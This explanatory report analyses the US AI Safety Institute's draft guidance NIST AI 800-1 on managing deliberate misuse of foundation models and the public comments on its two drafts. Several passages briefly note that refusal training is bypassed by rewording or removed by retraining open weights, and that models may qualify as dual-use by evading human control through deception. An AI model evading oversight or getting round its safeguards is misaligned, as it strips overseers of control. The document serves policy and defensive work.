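# Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models: The US AI Safety Institute's Draft Guidance (NIST AI 800-1)

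## What the guidance covers and how it came about

NIST AI 800-1 is a set of voluntary U.S. government guidelines for organizations that develop large AI models. It advises them on anticipating, measuring and reducing the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause serious harm, for instance to develop a biological weapon or to attack computer networks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI), then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote the guidelines. NIST is the Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. It does not regulate AI companies and cannot compel a developer to follow the guidelines.

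The U.S. AI Safety Institute published two public drafts of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the first in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. The second is much longer: its last appendix, on cyber misuse, begins on page 47, while the first draft's appendices end on page 19.

Voluntary guidance from NIST can become an obligation. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, raised this in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). It cited Colorado's AI law as a case where legislators had written NIST guidance into statute, and it urged AISI to draft each practice with the awareness that a regulator might one day require it.

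### Legal basis

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. In section 4.1(a)(ii), he directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines that would enable AI developers to conduct red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model or its protections fail, as an adversary would. Only one of the 20 practices in the second draft covers red-teaming a model's safeguards. The other 19 rely on subparagraph (A) of the same section, which calls more broadly for guidelines on "assessing and managing the safety, security, and trustworthiness" of dual-use foundation models.

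For the second draft, AISI also cited the National Security Memorandum on AI of October 24, 2024. Section 3.3(e)(ii) of the memorandum directs AISI to issue guidance for developers on how to test, evaluate and manage the risks of these models. NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025), which opened the second round of comments, does not list the memorandum among its formal authorities. It lists only the executive order, which President Trump revoked within days of the notice, and 15 U.S.C. 272, the statute that sets out NIST's functions.

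### AISI and its consortium

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced AISI at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit on November 1, 2023, two days after the order. The next day NIST (2023) called for members of a consortium that would support the new institute with expertise, models and data. The AI Safety Institute Consortium started in February 2024 with more than 200 members. NIST's (2024) membership list includes AI developers such as Anthropic and Amazon, the research group Apollo Research, Bank of America and, provisionally, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO trade union federation.

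NIST said at the launch that the consortium would contribute to the work the order required, including guidelines on red-teaming, capability evaluations and risk management. The public record does not make clear whether it contributed anything specific to AI 800-1. By December 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, members had worked on evaluating chemical and biological misuse risks and on safeguards against intentional misuse. The second draft, which came out a month later, covers both subjects at length. But NIST did not mention AI 800-1 in its account of the meeting, and AISI did not mention the consortium in the main text of either draft. In a slide presentation, NIST credits AI 800-1 and four other products under the order to AISI and NIST's AI Innovation Lab.

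Comments from the first round also suggest a limited role. SIIA recommended that AISI work closely with the consortium's Task Force 5.1 before finalizing the guidance, which it would have had little reason to do if the task force had already shaped it. Jonas Schuett, a member of the task force, submitted *GovAI Comments on NIST AI 800-1* through the public process on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford.

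In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption. It also restarted the chemical and biological security task group. In its July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST said activities would resume "in earnest" in August.

### Which models count

AISI took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the executive order. Such a model has learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (finding patterns in raw data without human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and it is useful in a wide range of contexts. Finally, it performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

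- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in many kinds of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model with dangerous capabilities counts as a dual-use foundation model even if its developer has added safeguards, such as making a chatbot refuse every dangerous request.

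The size requirement is the weakest part of the definition. AISI acknowledges in a footnote that small, specialized models can also be dangerous, yet the guidance doesn't cover them. AISI warns elsewhere in the draft that parameter count is an imprecise guide to what a model can do and has an uncertain relationship to misuse risk.

### Which risks count

The guidance covers deliberate misuse. Some of the harms are already happening, such as the use of models to generate child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent. Others are possible future harms, above all help with biological or chemical weapons. AISI also lists cyberattacks, which have their own appendix in the second draft.

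In the second draft, AISI defines misuse risk as a combination of the probability that deliberate misuse will cause harm and the magnitude of that harm. A rare event with mass casualties and a frequent event with one victim each time can therefore both be serious misuse risks. AISI says in both drafts that the risk depends not only on the model but also on society's defenses and on the motives and resources of the people who might misuse it. For example, an attacker with perfect written instructions may still lack the laboratory needed to follow them.

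In the second draft, AISI also limited the guidance to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a would-be attacker could find a model's answers just as easily with a search engine, its marginal risk is low, even if the answers look alarming. In the first draft, AISI had asked developers to compare a model with the alternatives available to an attacker, but had not limited the guidance's scope to marginal risk. SIIA had pressed for a marginal-risk approach, citing a report on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify) by another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. In that report, the agency argued that regulators should not restrict open-weight models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks. One difficulty is that AISI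 counts existing AI models among the existing tools, so each release raises the baseline for the next. A series of models could each add little risk while the total grows a lot.

In the first draft, AISI listed bias, discrimination and hallucination (confident false output) as outside the guidance's scope, and in both drafts it excluded accidental harm to public safety. For risks it does not cover, the guidance refers developers chiefly to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 and the companion profile on generative AI. That profile, which NIST finalized on the day it released the first draft of AI 800-1, covers 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions.

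### How the document is organized

The core of the guidance is a list of seven objectives. Their names in the second draft are:

1. Identify potential misuse risk
2. Plan to manage misuse risk
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)
4. Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments
5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments
6. Monitor and respond to misuse
7. Disclose misuse risk management practices

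The objectives roughly follow the life of a model, from planning through release to public use, though planning, protection and disclosure may apply at every stage. AISI asks developers to treat the objectives as a whole and revisit them as the model changes.

Each objective has three levels beneath it. A practice is a suggested way to reach the objective, a recommendation is advice on carrying out the practice well, and documentation records whether and how a developer did it. For example, one practice under Objective 6 is to create bounties. The main recommendation is a program that rewards researchers for finding flaws in a model and reporting them under the developer's disclosure policy. The documentation consists of the bounty terms and the process for submitting flaws.

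Developers may replace a practice with one of their own, preferably with a written explanation of why it works at least as well. AISI also acknowledges in the second draft that some objectives may not be fully achievable with current science, in which case the practices serve mainly to make progress toward them. This partly addresses SIIA's request that AISI label a practice "aspirational" wherever no technical guidance for it existed.

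In the first draft, AISI described the documentation level as information that a developer could share with the public or with selected parties. The second draft describes it as examples of information for "internal record-keeping or external information sharing". A developer can now follow the guidance on documentation while keeping much of the record private, although the guidance still recommends public transparency reports under its seventh objective.

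### Who should act

Both drafts are mainly for a model's initial developer, the organization that first builds it. AISI focuses on the initial developer because it knows most about the model's design and basic capabilities and controls how the model first becomes available to others. The developer can also act early, so that its precautions carry over into products that other companies build on the model.

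SIIA objected that this expected too much of developers. The amount of misuse depends heavily on who uses a model and for what, and the developer of an open-weight model has little control over either. NIST had asked commenters how the guidance could better reflect the roles of companies along the supply chain. AISI responded by adding a section on eight groups other than developers.

| Group | What AISI suggests | Most relevant objectives |
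|---|---|---|
| Compute providers, such as cloud companies | Protect model weights with physical security and cybersecurity | 3 |
| Model hosting platforms | Set terms of service that reduce misuse; monitor for misuse and report it | 6, 7 |
| Companies that adapt models, build applications or deploy them | Start from the developer's risk information and manage the risks of their own product | All, especially 5 and 6 |
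| Distribution platforms, such as app stores | Set terms of service, add safeguards, monitor for misuse and report it | 6, 7 |
| Third-party evaluators and auditors | Complement developers' own assessments and help define standards for audits | 1, 4, 5, 6 |
| Academics and external researchers | Develop new safeguards and ways to measure risk | 1, 4, 5 |
| Government agencies | Study sensitive risks in classified settings, enforce the law, strengthen society's resilience | None named |
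| Users and the public | Report misuse and flaws in models | None named |

SIIA had asked NIST to reframe the document around the whole supply chain, but AISI added only two pages, mostly about what each group "can" do. Developers remain responsible for the detailed practices.

### Two rounds of comments

NIST released the first draft on July 26, 2024, 270 days after the executive order, according to its *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. The public had until September 9, about six weeks, to comment. NIST's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024) listed five optional questions, which covered the supply chain, practical obstacles, differences between types of release and types of output, the role of real-world monitoring, and how to document useful information without exposing trade secrets. NIST did not accept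 confidential submissions, so companies could include only information they were willing to make public.

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society gave feedback in this round, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST announced the second draft on January 15, 2025 and took comments until March 15. The main additions, besides the supply chain section and the emphasis on marginal risk, were appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse, as well as changes to make the guidance more useful to developers of open-weight models.

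The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the first draft but thought it left out important risks. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), it pointed to the need for future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The second draft did not fill this gap, and AISI kept the footnote that excludes accidental harm. The closest it came to an exception was in the chemical and biological appendix, where AISI says organizations may also consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise, which does not cover misaligned models.

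AISI did not explain why it limited the guidance to misuse, but it had a practical reason. Much of the method starts from a threat profile, a description of who might misuse a model, for which task, how, and with what harm. An accident involves no such person, and a misaligned model would need a different kind of analysis. Still, the exclusion fits awkwardly with the executive order, under which a model can qualify as dual-use because it is good at evading human control. In the introduction to the first draft, AISI had at least listed aiding "deception and obfuscation" among the forms of misuse, but it removed those words from the second draft.

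MIRI's other proposals had mixed results. It wanted developers to keep a track record of their predictions about capabilities, and AISI added a similar practice of comparing past risk assessments with the actual impact of similar models, where the information is available. MIRI also wanted documentation to be public by default, but AISI moved in the opposite direction by allowing for internal records. Its request for outside review of risk thresholds no longer applied once AISI removed the practice of setting them. MIRI had also warned that evaluations could create a false sense of security, because nobody yet understands AI systems well enough to be confident in the results.

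## Anticipating and measuring misuse

Under the second draft, a developer begins to forecast misuse before training a model (Objective 1) and then tests the model to check the forecast (Objective 4).

### Forecasting from existing models

Developers cannot test a model before it exists, so the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) advises them to start with a proxy model, an already deployed model with similar capabilities. The developer gathers evidence on how often people misuse the proxy, how useful it is for harmful work, and how well its safeguards (measures that make a model harder to misuse) work, then estimates how the planned model will differ. AISI prefers widely used and studied proxies because they offer the most evidence. Weaker models can help too, since any risk they already pose should be a priority to measure in the stronger model.

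Developers building models far beyond existing ones need this method most, but it works worst for them because they have no close proxy. AISI asks these developers to state how uncertain their forecasts are. If a model might need stronger protection, the developer should consider testing it more often during development and planning more safeguards. AISI also suggests letting experts experiment with partly trained versions to find forms of misuse that nobody had listed.

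In the first draft, AISI placed this forecast after the threat profiles and the impact assessment. The new order is more logical because a developer can hardly say who would misuse a model without some idea of what it will be able to do.

### Threat profiles

The developer next writes threat profiles, still before training. In the second draft, AISI added that each profile should describe the chain of tasks that leads to harm and how the model's capabilities affect each task, since a model may help with only some of them. A single capability can need several profiles because, for example, a criminal group and a government would use automated vulnerability discovery differently.

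For chemical and biological misuse, AISI describes three kinds of non-state actor: an organized violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. The developer then considers which barriers the model could lower for each. Some are technical, such as missing laboratory skills, and others are operational, such as a lack of money or equipment. AISI also lists motivational barriers, since a model could raise the risk just by making a difficult project look manageable.

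Developers know little about real attackers, so AISI expects government agencies to supply much of that information. AISI considers detailed chemical and biological threat profiles necessary mainly when a model may go beyond what malicious actors can already get. In other cases, a comparison with a proxy model is usually enough.

In the cyber appendix, AISI groups attackers by motive and sophistication. It then distinguishes three ways a model could increase the damage they do:

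- automation, which lets each attacker attempt more attacks;
- attainment, which makes each attempt more likely to succeed;
- accessibility, which lets more people attempt attacks.

The research organization RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) had called for more specific recommendations on threat profiles, among other things. The appendices provide these recommendations for two areas. No appendix covers sexual abuse material and intimate images, which AISI names as harms that are already happening.

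### Estimating the added risk

For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, compared with what attackers could do using existing tools. The estimate depends heavily on the attacker. A professional laboratory may already be able to produce a known pathogen, so a model adds little to that risk, but it might help a novice more.

AISI works through one numerical example, in the cyber appendix. A model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Suppose that each attack used to take 10 hours, so that an attacker could carry out four in a 40-hour week. With 2 of the 10 hours automated, the attacker can carry out five. In general, automating a fraction *f* of the work multiplies the number of attacks by 1/(1 − *f*):

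1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25

The risk the model adds is the new total minus the baseline, or 0.25 times the baseline. If this type of attack caused $2 billion of damage a year (an invented figure), the new total would be $2.5 billion and the added risk $500 million a year. The multiplier rises steeply as a model automates more of the work. Automating half of it would double the number of attacks, and automating 90% would allow ten times as many.

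The calculation assumes that attackers turn all the time they save into further attacks that do as much damage as before. The true effect could be smaller, because each additional target may be harder to break into than the last, or larger, because more people may try if attacks are easier. AISI suggests that developers work out the direction of such effects and correct for them, but it does not say how and acknowledges that experts have not agreed on a best approach. The baseline is also uncertain. It should include indirect losses and spending on defenses, and some harms, such as those to national security or privacy, are hard to express in dollars.

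This method suits common attacks. For rare and very damaging events, AISI offers another formula:

added risk = impact × increase in likelihood

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack would cause $50 billion of damage and that a model raises its yearly probability from 1% to 1.2%. The added risk is $50 billion × 0.002, or $100 million a year. AISI suggests basing the inputs on several independent expert estimates or on past major attacks. Small disagreements between experts change the result a lot. If one expert thought the probability would rise by 0.1 percentage points and another by a full point, their estimates of the added risk would be $50 million and $500 million a year.

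### Testing what a model can do

Under Objective 4, the developer tests the model during training, after training, and once it is part of a product. AISI suggests starting with cheap tests, often automated ones, and moving to expensive tests only if the results are unclear or worrying.

A simple test can rule out a dangerous capability, but a developer usually needs a more realistic test to confirm one. If a model cannot find security flaws in short pieces of code, it will almost certainly fail to find them in a large, well-defended system. But a model may pass the simple test and still fail at the real task, where the code is longer and the defenders respond.

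Testing models on simpler tasks first is becoming less useful as models improve. AISI notes in the chemical and biological appendix that the best models often match human experts on tasks simpler than actual misuse, so tests of those tasks can't rule out much risk. Developers of the strongest models will often have to go straight to the costly tests.

A low score is poor evidence that a model lacks a capability if the testers did not try hard to bring it out. AISI therefore asks developers to get the best performance they can out of a model, which is called elicitation. They can improve the prompts, train the model further on relevant data, or build software around it that lets it use tools. For cyber tests, AISI suggests practicing on a separate set of tasks, reading the records of failed attempts, and giving the model the tools that a human expert would use. An attacker who can easily check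 whether an attack works needs only one success out of many tries, so an average score can understate the danger.

Testers have limited time, while attackers and ordinary users may keep finding better ways to use a model for months after its release. AISI asks developers to account for this gap when interpreting test results if attackers could put in more effort than the testers did, which means assuming the model is more capable than its score suggests. AISI says the field still needs better methods for estimating how much more capable.

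*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) is more pessimistic, arguing that current evaluations are extremely likely to overlook important threats or draw out too little of a model's capability. Testers can compensate if they have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. But they lose most of that advantage once anyone can download the model or someone steals it. Evaluations of open-weight models therefore need a larger allowance for threats and capabilities that testers missed.

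Testers must make sure that a model has not seen the test answers in training. Such exposure is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where many tests use published vulnerabilities or puzzles with solutions online. AISI recommends keeping some test data private and measuring any overlap with the training data.

### How close a test comes to real misuse

AISI's measurement appendix describes the main choices in designing a test. A test can use a list of questions, a working computer, a conversation with a person, a laboratory or a simulation. Testers can grade responses against known answers, which is simple but suits only some questions. Experts can instead judge whether a response would help an attacker, or testers can check the outcome, such as whether a laboratory procedure worked. An AI system can apply the experts' criteria, though AISI warns that this may introduce more errors.

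The appendix also covers how closely a test resembles the misuse it stands for, which largely determines what a developer can conclude.

| Relation to real misuse | Example | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorized attempt to break into a real computer system | Real-world capability, fairly directly |
| Safe substitute | Making a harmless biological agent with similar properties | Real-world capability, if the substitute is equally difficult |
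| One step of the task | A laboratory step that novices find especially hard | Failure suggests that the model would not help much with the whole task |
| Similar skills | Ordinary laboratory work with a model's help | A rough estimate, weaker the more the tasks differ |
| Simpler task | Finding flaws in short pieces of code | Failure suggests low risk; success settles little |

### From question sets to laboratory studies

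Of the four main types of test in the chemical and biological appendix, automated benchmarks are the quickest. They consist of hundreds or thousands of questions on relevant topics. Assistant tasks are more realistic. The model gives detailed guidance on a specific piece of work, and graders assess whether the guidance is accurate and feasible. In an expert assessment, specialists such as virologists may question the model at length, as a malicious user might.

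These tests examine what a model writes, while an uplift study compares what people can do with a model's help to what others can do without it. The simplest uplift studies use tasks on a computer. Others cover a whole misuse scenario on paper or take place in a laboratory. AISI considers laboratory studies the most comprehensive but also the most resource-intensive, and it recommends using harmless substitutes for dangerous agents.

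AISI advises that studies with human participants have a sample large enough to rule out a worrying effect, which a small study finding "no significant difference" does not do. Participants should have about as much skill as the attackers in the threat profile, and the two groups must not share information. Laboratory studies should last long enough for several attempts, because people often improve after failing. Researchers should also look at partial progress and at the best performers, since a few very successful participants could indicate a serious risk even if the average barely changes.

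A randomized trial from the summer of 2025 illustrates why this advice matters. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together modeled work with viruses. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, a difference of about one person, but the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

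The main result is reassuring, but so few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect on completion. The range for a typical task runs from a slight disadvantage to more than a doubling of success. By AISI's standard, the trial did not rule out a worrying effect. It also tested only models from mid-2025, so a developer could not assume the result holds for stronger ones.

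### What a comparison between models assumes

Few developers can afford a laboratory study for every model, so AISI suggests comparing a new model with one that researchers have already studied. In its example, laboratory studies have found that model A provides "sufficient uplift" for making viruses. Model B scores much lower than A on written questions about laboratory troubleshooting, so B's developer might conclude that its risk is manageable.

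The conclusion doesn't follow from those facts alone. If A is dangerous, B could be less dangerous than A and still dangerous. The comparison would be more convincing if the studies had found that A gave too little help to matter.

The example makes more sense in terms of marginal risk. If attackers can already use model A, a weaker model B may add little risk. But this depends on the kind of access they have to each model. If A is available only through a service that blocks dangerous requests, and anyone can download B and remove its safeguards, B may give attackers help they could not get from A.

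Either way, the developer has to assume that scores on written questions predict usefulness in a laboratory equally well for both models. This assumption could be wrong if B is poor at written questions but good at interpreting photographs of experiments. The testers must also have tried equally hard to draw out each model's abilities, or B's score may be low only because they tried less hard with B.

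### Red-teaming the safeguards

The second practice of Objective 4 is to red-team the model's safeguards. AISI recommends giving the red team a clear goal, a measure of success and an incentive to succeed. The team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would, and the developer should consider waiving terms of service that would hinder the team's work.

If the team uses a safe substitute for the real goal, the substitute must be at least as easy. Otherwise, an attacker might achieve the real goal even though the team failed at the substitute. If attackers would have more time or expertise than the team, the developer can compensate by giving the team more access or by splitting a complex task into parts. AISI also asks developers to find the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds, from ordinary use through an online service to full control of the model's parameters.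 A safeguard that works well against ordinary users may be useless against someone who has downloaded the model.

In the first draft, AISI told developers to rely on external experts who were meaningfully independent of the company. AISI weakened this in the second draft, making independence one of several factors to consider when choosing a red team, alongside expertise and diversity of perspectives. A developer could therefore follow the guidance with a team of its own employees.

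### What remains hard to measure

AISI lists seven difficulties in managing misuse risk:

1. Foundation models have so many uses that developers cannot foresee every form of misuse.
2. A model is only one part of the risk, since many harms also require equipment, materials or distribution.
3. The size of a model and the resources used to train it are imprecise guides to its dangerous capabilities.
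4. Testers struggle to imitate real attackers, and a realistic imitation may be dangerous or unethical.
5. Results on one task may not carry over to another, or to the real world.
6. Some assessments need rare expertise or closely guarded information.
7. Safeguards are often easy to get around, and methods for testing them are at an early stage.

In the first round of comments, Abbate and Lekas argued on behalf of SIIA that AISI had not adjusted its recommendations to fit these difficulties. They said that without robust technical guidance, many of the practices could create unrealistic expectations of developers. In the second draft, AISI added a recommendation to account for the immaturity of some methods when interpreting results, but it did not adopt the "aspirational" label that SIIA had requested. The appendices do identify some immature methods, such as automated tests of social engineering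 (manipulating people into giving access or information), which are less developed than tests of technical hacking.

Other commenters wanted AISI to ask for more testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called for expanded guidance on elicitation and robust safeguards. METR (2024) had already published a testing protocol with advice on estimating capabilities that testing may not have fully elicited. AISI's first draft called for testing systems "reasonably optimized" for the task, but the second tells developers to maximize performance and explains how in part of its cyber appendix.

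Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (Princeton CITP 2024) thought AISI was testing too narrow a target. In their view, many of the most serious threats would come from AI agents, systems that can take a series of actions on their own, such as finding a vulnerability and then exploiting it. They asked developers to test models as parts of such systems and to release testing environments that independent researchers could use. They also pointed out that an existing model with better software or more computing power might match the offensive capabilities of a new generation. A fair estimate of marginal risk would then have to compare the new model with the old one after those improvements.

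In the second draft, AISI added tests in which a model works on a computer by itself, asked developers to consider whether agents could carry out entire attacks, and suggested controlling for computing costs when comparing models. It did not ask developers to release their testing environments, so outside researchers who try to reproduce the tests from published descriptions may have to build the environments themselves.

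## Securing, releasing and monitoring a model

Once a developer has estimated how much risk a model would add, it has to decide how to respond. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) covers these decisions under Objectives 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7.

The following example, in which the model and all figures are invented, shows how the steps fit together. A developer plans to offer Juniper, a general-purpose model, through an online service. Juniper is unusually good at troubleshooting laboratory work, which is useful to biologists but could also help someone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer estimates that releasing Juniper without safeguards would add $200 million a year in expected harm.

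### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Under Objective 2, the developer lists the measures it would need for each dangerous capability and explains why it expects them to be enough. It weighs their benefits and drawbacks and plans for the time, staff and research they require. It also decides in advance what it will do if tests show the measures are inadequate.

In the first draft, AISI asked developers to set and document a risk threshold for each threat profile, meaning a level of risk they would consider unacceptable. AISI removed this practice from the second draft. Developers now choose measures in light of their own "organizational risk tolerances". AISI doesn't ask them to write those tolerances down beforehand, though under Objective 5 it still asks them to document that a release was within them. Juniper's developer could therefore test the model first and decide afterwards how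 much risk to tolerate.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group, praised the first draft's thresholds in its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The second draft dropped them, and in March 2025 CAIP asked AISI to have companies define which levels of risk are unacceptable before measuring risk.

Schuett and colleagues, writing in a personal capacity as researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had a different objection to the first draft. They thought risk estimates were still too unreliable for a developer to decide on a release by comparing an estimate with a risk threshold, and preferred to base the decision on capability thresholds. For example, a developer would specify a benchmark score or a result in an uplift study in advance, and would release a model that exceeded it only with adequate protections. Capability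 thresholds are easier to check but harder to justify in principle, so the researchers suggested using risk thresholds to help set them.

AISI's guidance now links capabilities to protective measures, but it does not ask developers to name the test result that would trigger a given measure.

### Protecting the weights

Anyone who stole Juniper's weights (its parameters) could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under Objective 3, the developer assesses how likely theft is, including theft with an employee's help, and may hire testers to try to break in. AISI suggests protections against copying large amounts of data out of the company, limits on which employees can access the weights, and systems that require two people to act together. Developers should also guard against extraction attacks, in which someone tries to reconstruct part of a model by querying it.

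How much security a model needs depends on who is likely to attack it. In the chemical and biological appendix, AISI says user verification and basic restrictions on an online service can manage many of the risks, because they keep out unsophisticated actors. A developer may not need the strongest protection for its weights unless it expects capable, well-funded attackers. Cyber misuse is harder to manage this way because the people who want the model may be skilled hackers, possibly working for a government.

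AISI called this objective "Manage the risks of model theft" in the first draft and "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)" in the second. The new title changes less than it seems to, because AISI had already defined theft to include bypassing security to use a model and limited the objective to cases where secrecy was necessary to manage misuse.

The title does make the limit clearer to developers who publish their weights. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, had asked for this clarification in its 2024 comments. It worried that the first draft implied models should be closed, and wanted AISI to say that only proprietary models need confidentiality.

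AISI also removed the practice of comparing the risk of theft with the company's tolerance for it before developing a more capable model. It kept the most demanding part, recommending that a developer that relies on secrecy build the model only if the risk of unauthorized access is low enough, and adjust or halt development if it learns that the risk has risen.

Other commenters wanted more detail on security. In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the think tank IAPS asked for fuller guidance on theft. AISI made only modest changes in response to such requests, naming relevant NIST security publications and adding two-person control as an example. Schuett and colleagues had suggested covering physical security as well as cybersecurity, and AISI added physical security to the planning practice under Objective 2.

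The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) wanted the objective to cover data breaches too. It pointed out that attackers can sometimes use a model's answers to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. AISI did not adopt this, and its definition still covers only access to the model and to information that would help someone re-create it. EPIC had also asked AISI to include bias in the guidance, arguing that attackers can exploit it. AISI deleted the sentence that excluded bias but added no practice to address it.

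### Choosing safeguards

AISI lists six kinds of protective measure in an appendix to the second draft. Some remain much more effective than others once anyone can download the model's weights.

| Measure | Examples | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the training | Remove dangerous material from the training data; train the model to refuse harmful requests | Users can retrain the model to undo much of this |
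| Detect and block misuse | Scan requests and responses; suspend accounts | Works only where a company hosts the model |
| Limit access | Reserve risky features for vetted users; withdraw the model | The developer can no longer do this |
| Release in stages | Start with a small audience; offer an online service before publishing weights | Has to happen before publication |
| Work with others on real-world protections | Fix vulnerable software; screen orders for synthetic DNA | Still works |
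| Stop or delay development | Change the development plan | Has to happen before publication |

Every measure has drawbacks. A model trained without dangerous biological data may still develop dangerous capabilities by generalizing from other areas of biology, and it may be less useful to legitimate researchers. Misuse is difficult to detect in cybersecurity because an attacker looking for a vulnerability and a programmer trying to fix one may make the same request. An attacker can also split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless.

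AISI also notes that a model trained to decline harmful requests will often comply if someone rewords them. It therefore tells developers to gather evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, such as by red-teaming it.

Suppose that Juniper's developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a system that scans for them. In tests, the two safeguards together stop 75% of attempts at misuse. The simplest estimate of the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is:

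$200 million × (1 − 0.75) = $50 million a year

This is probably too optimistic. The safeguards will mostly stop the least skilled attackers, and those who get through may be the most able to cause harm, so the expected harm could fall by much less than 75%.

### Deciding how to release the model

Attackers will have far more time than Juniper's red team had, so the developer leaves a margin of safety, as AISI suggests. It assumes that the real risk could be $100 million a year, twice its estimate. That exceeds its tolerance of $80 million, so it should not release Juniper as planned.

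It considers tiered access instead. In the chemical and biological appendix, AISI sorts capabilities into three groups according to how useful and how dangerous they are:

- For capabilities with many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse, such as reviewing scientific literature, it suggests basic identity checks and monitoring.
- For capabilities that are very useful but could do serious harm, such as laboratory troubleshooting, it suggests also confirming that the user belongs to a suitable institution, along with closer monitoring.
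- For capabilities with few or no legitimate uses, such as help with spreading a dangerous agent, it suggests very restricted access and continuous monitoring.

Juniper's developer lets anyone who passes an identity check use the model for literature reviews, but only researchers at verified institutions can use it for laboratory troubleshooting. The developer blocks the third group of capabilities for all customers. It now estimates the residual risk at $30 million a year. Doubling this gives $60 million, which is within its tolerance, so it releases the model.

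The result depends heavily on two numbers that the developer chose itself. A competitor with a tolerance of $120 million could have released the same model without tiers and still followed the guidance. The doubling is also a guess, because AISI gives no method for calculating a margin of safety and says only that it should be larger for risks that are more severe or less certain.

The second draft also defines the margin less usefully. In the first draft, the margin was the gap between the estimated risk and the developer's tolerance, as in the Juniper example. In the second, it is a buffer between the estimated risk and the risk expected in the real world. Developers cannot use this allowance for error to decide when to hold back unless they also have a limit to compare it with.

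AISI also softened its advice on whether to deploy a model. In the first draft, it told developers to pursue only deployments whose risk they had adequately managed, and otherwise to consider whether a deployment should be "modified, delayed, or canceled". The second draft says "modified or delayed". Similarly, the first draft's advice on development included the option to "not develop the model at all", while the second mentions delay, although the entry's heading still refers to stopping development. The practical difference may be small, since a company can delay a model forever, but a developer following the second draft never has to consider cancellation explicitly.

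Schuett and colleagues had proposed a more formal decision, in which developers of the most capable models, such as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, would write a safety case before release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them. AISI did not adopt the proposal, though it does ask developers to record why they concluded that they had managed the risk adequately.

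For models that are very good at cyberattacks, AISI suggests giving verified defenders access first, so they can find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers can use the model. This gives defenders only a limited advantage, because many organizations are slow to install security updates and many old systems can no longer receive them.

### When anyone can download the weights

If Juniper's developer published the weights, tiered access would stop working. Users could run the model on their own computers, where the developer could not see their requests, and retrain it to stop refusing them. Withdrawing the model would not remove the copies people had already made. The developer would have to assume the added risk was close to the original $200 million a year, far above its tolerance.

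However, the added risk might be small if a similar model were already available for download. Much of the disagreement over open-weight models therefore depends on which other models are available.

The AI Alliance argued that the first draft placed an unfair burden on open developers by expecting them to monitor how people use a model, moderate its behavior and withdraw access. It thought the companies that build products on a model were often better able to do this because they know how their customers will use it. The same task can carry very different risks depending on the use, and summarizing a lunch menu is much less risky than summarizing terrorist threats. The Alliance wanted open developers to focus on what they can do, such as red-teaming a model before release, providing safety tools and guides, and collecting reports of problems afterwards.

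It also argued that more people can examine an open model and find its flaws, and that smaller organizations can build on it without depending on a few large companies. Andy Jung, associate counsel at the think tank TechFreedom, said in *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models* that the draft ignored the benefits of open source altogether. A research fellow at the Mercatus Center (2024) complained in a personal comment that AISI had treated open-source AI as an "inconvenient afterthought".

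Outside scrutiny is a weaker reason to release a model openly when the concern is deliberate misuse rather than ordinary defects. If researchers find a way around an open model's safeguards, the developer can publish a better version, but an attacker can keep using the old one, so the scrutiny helps mainly with later models.

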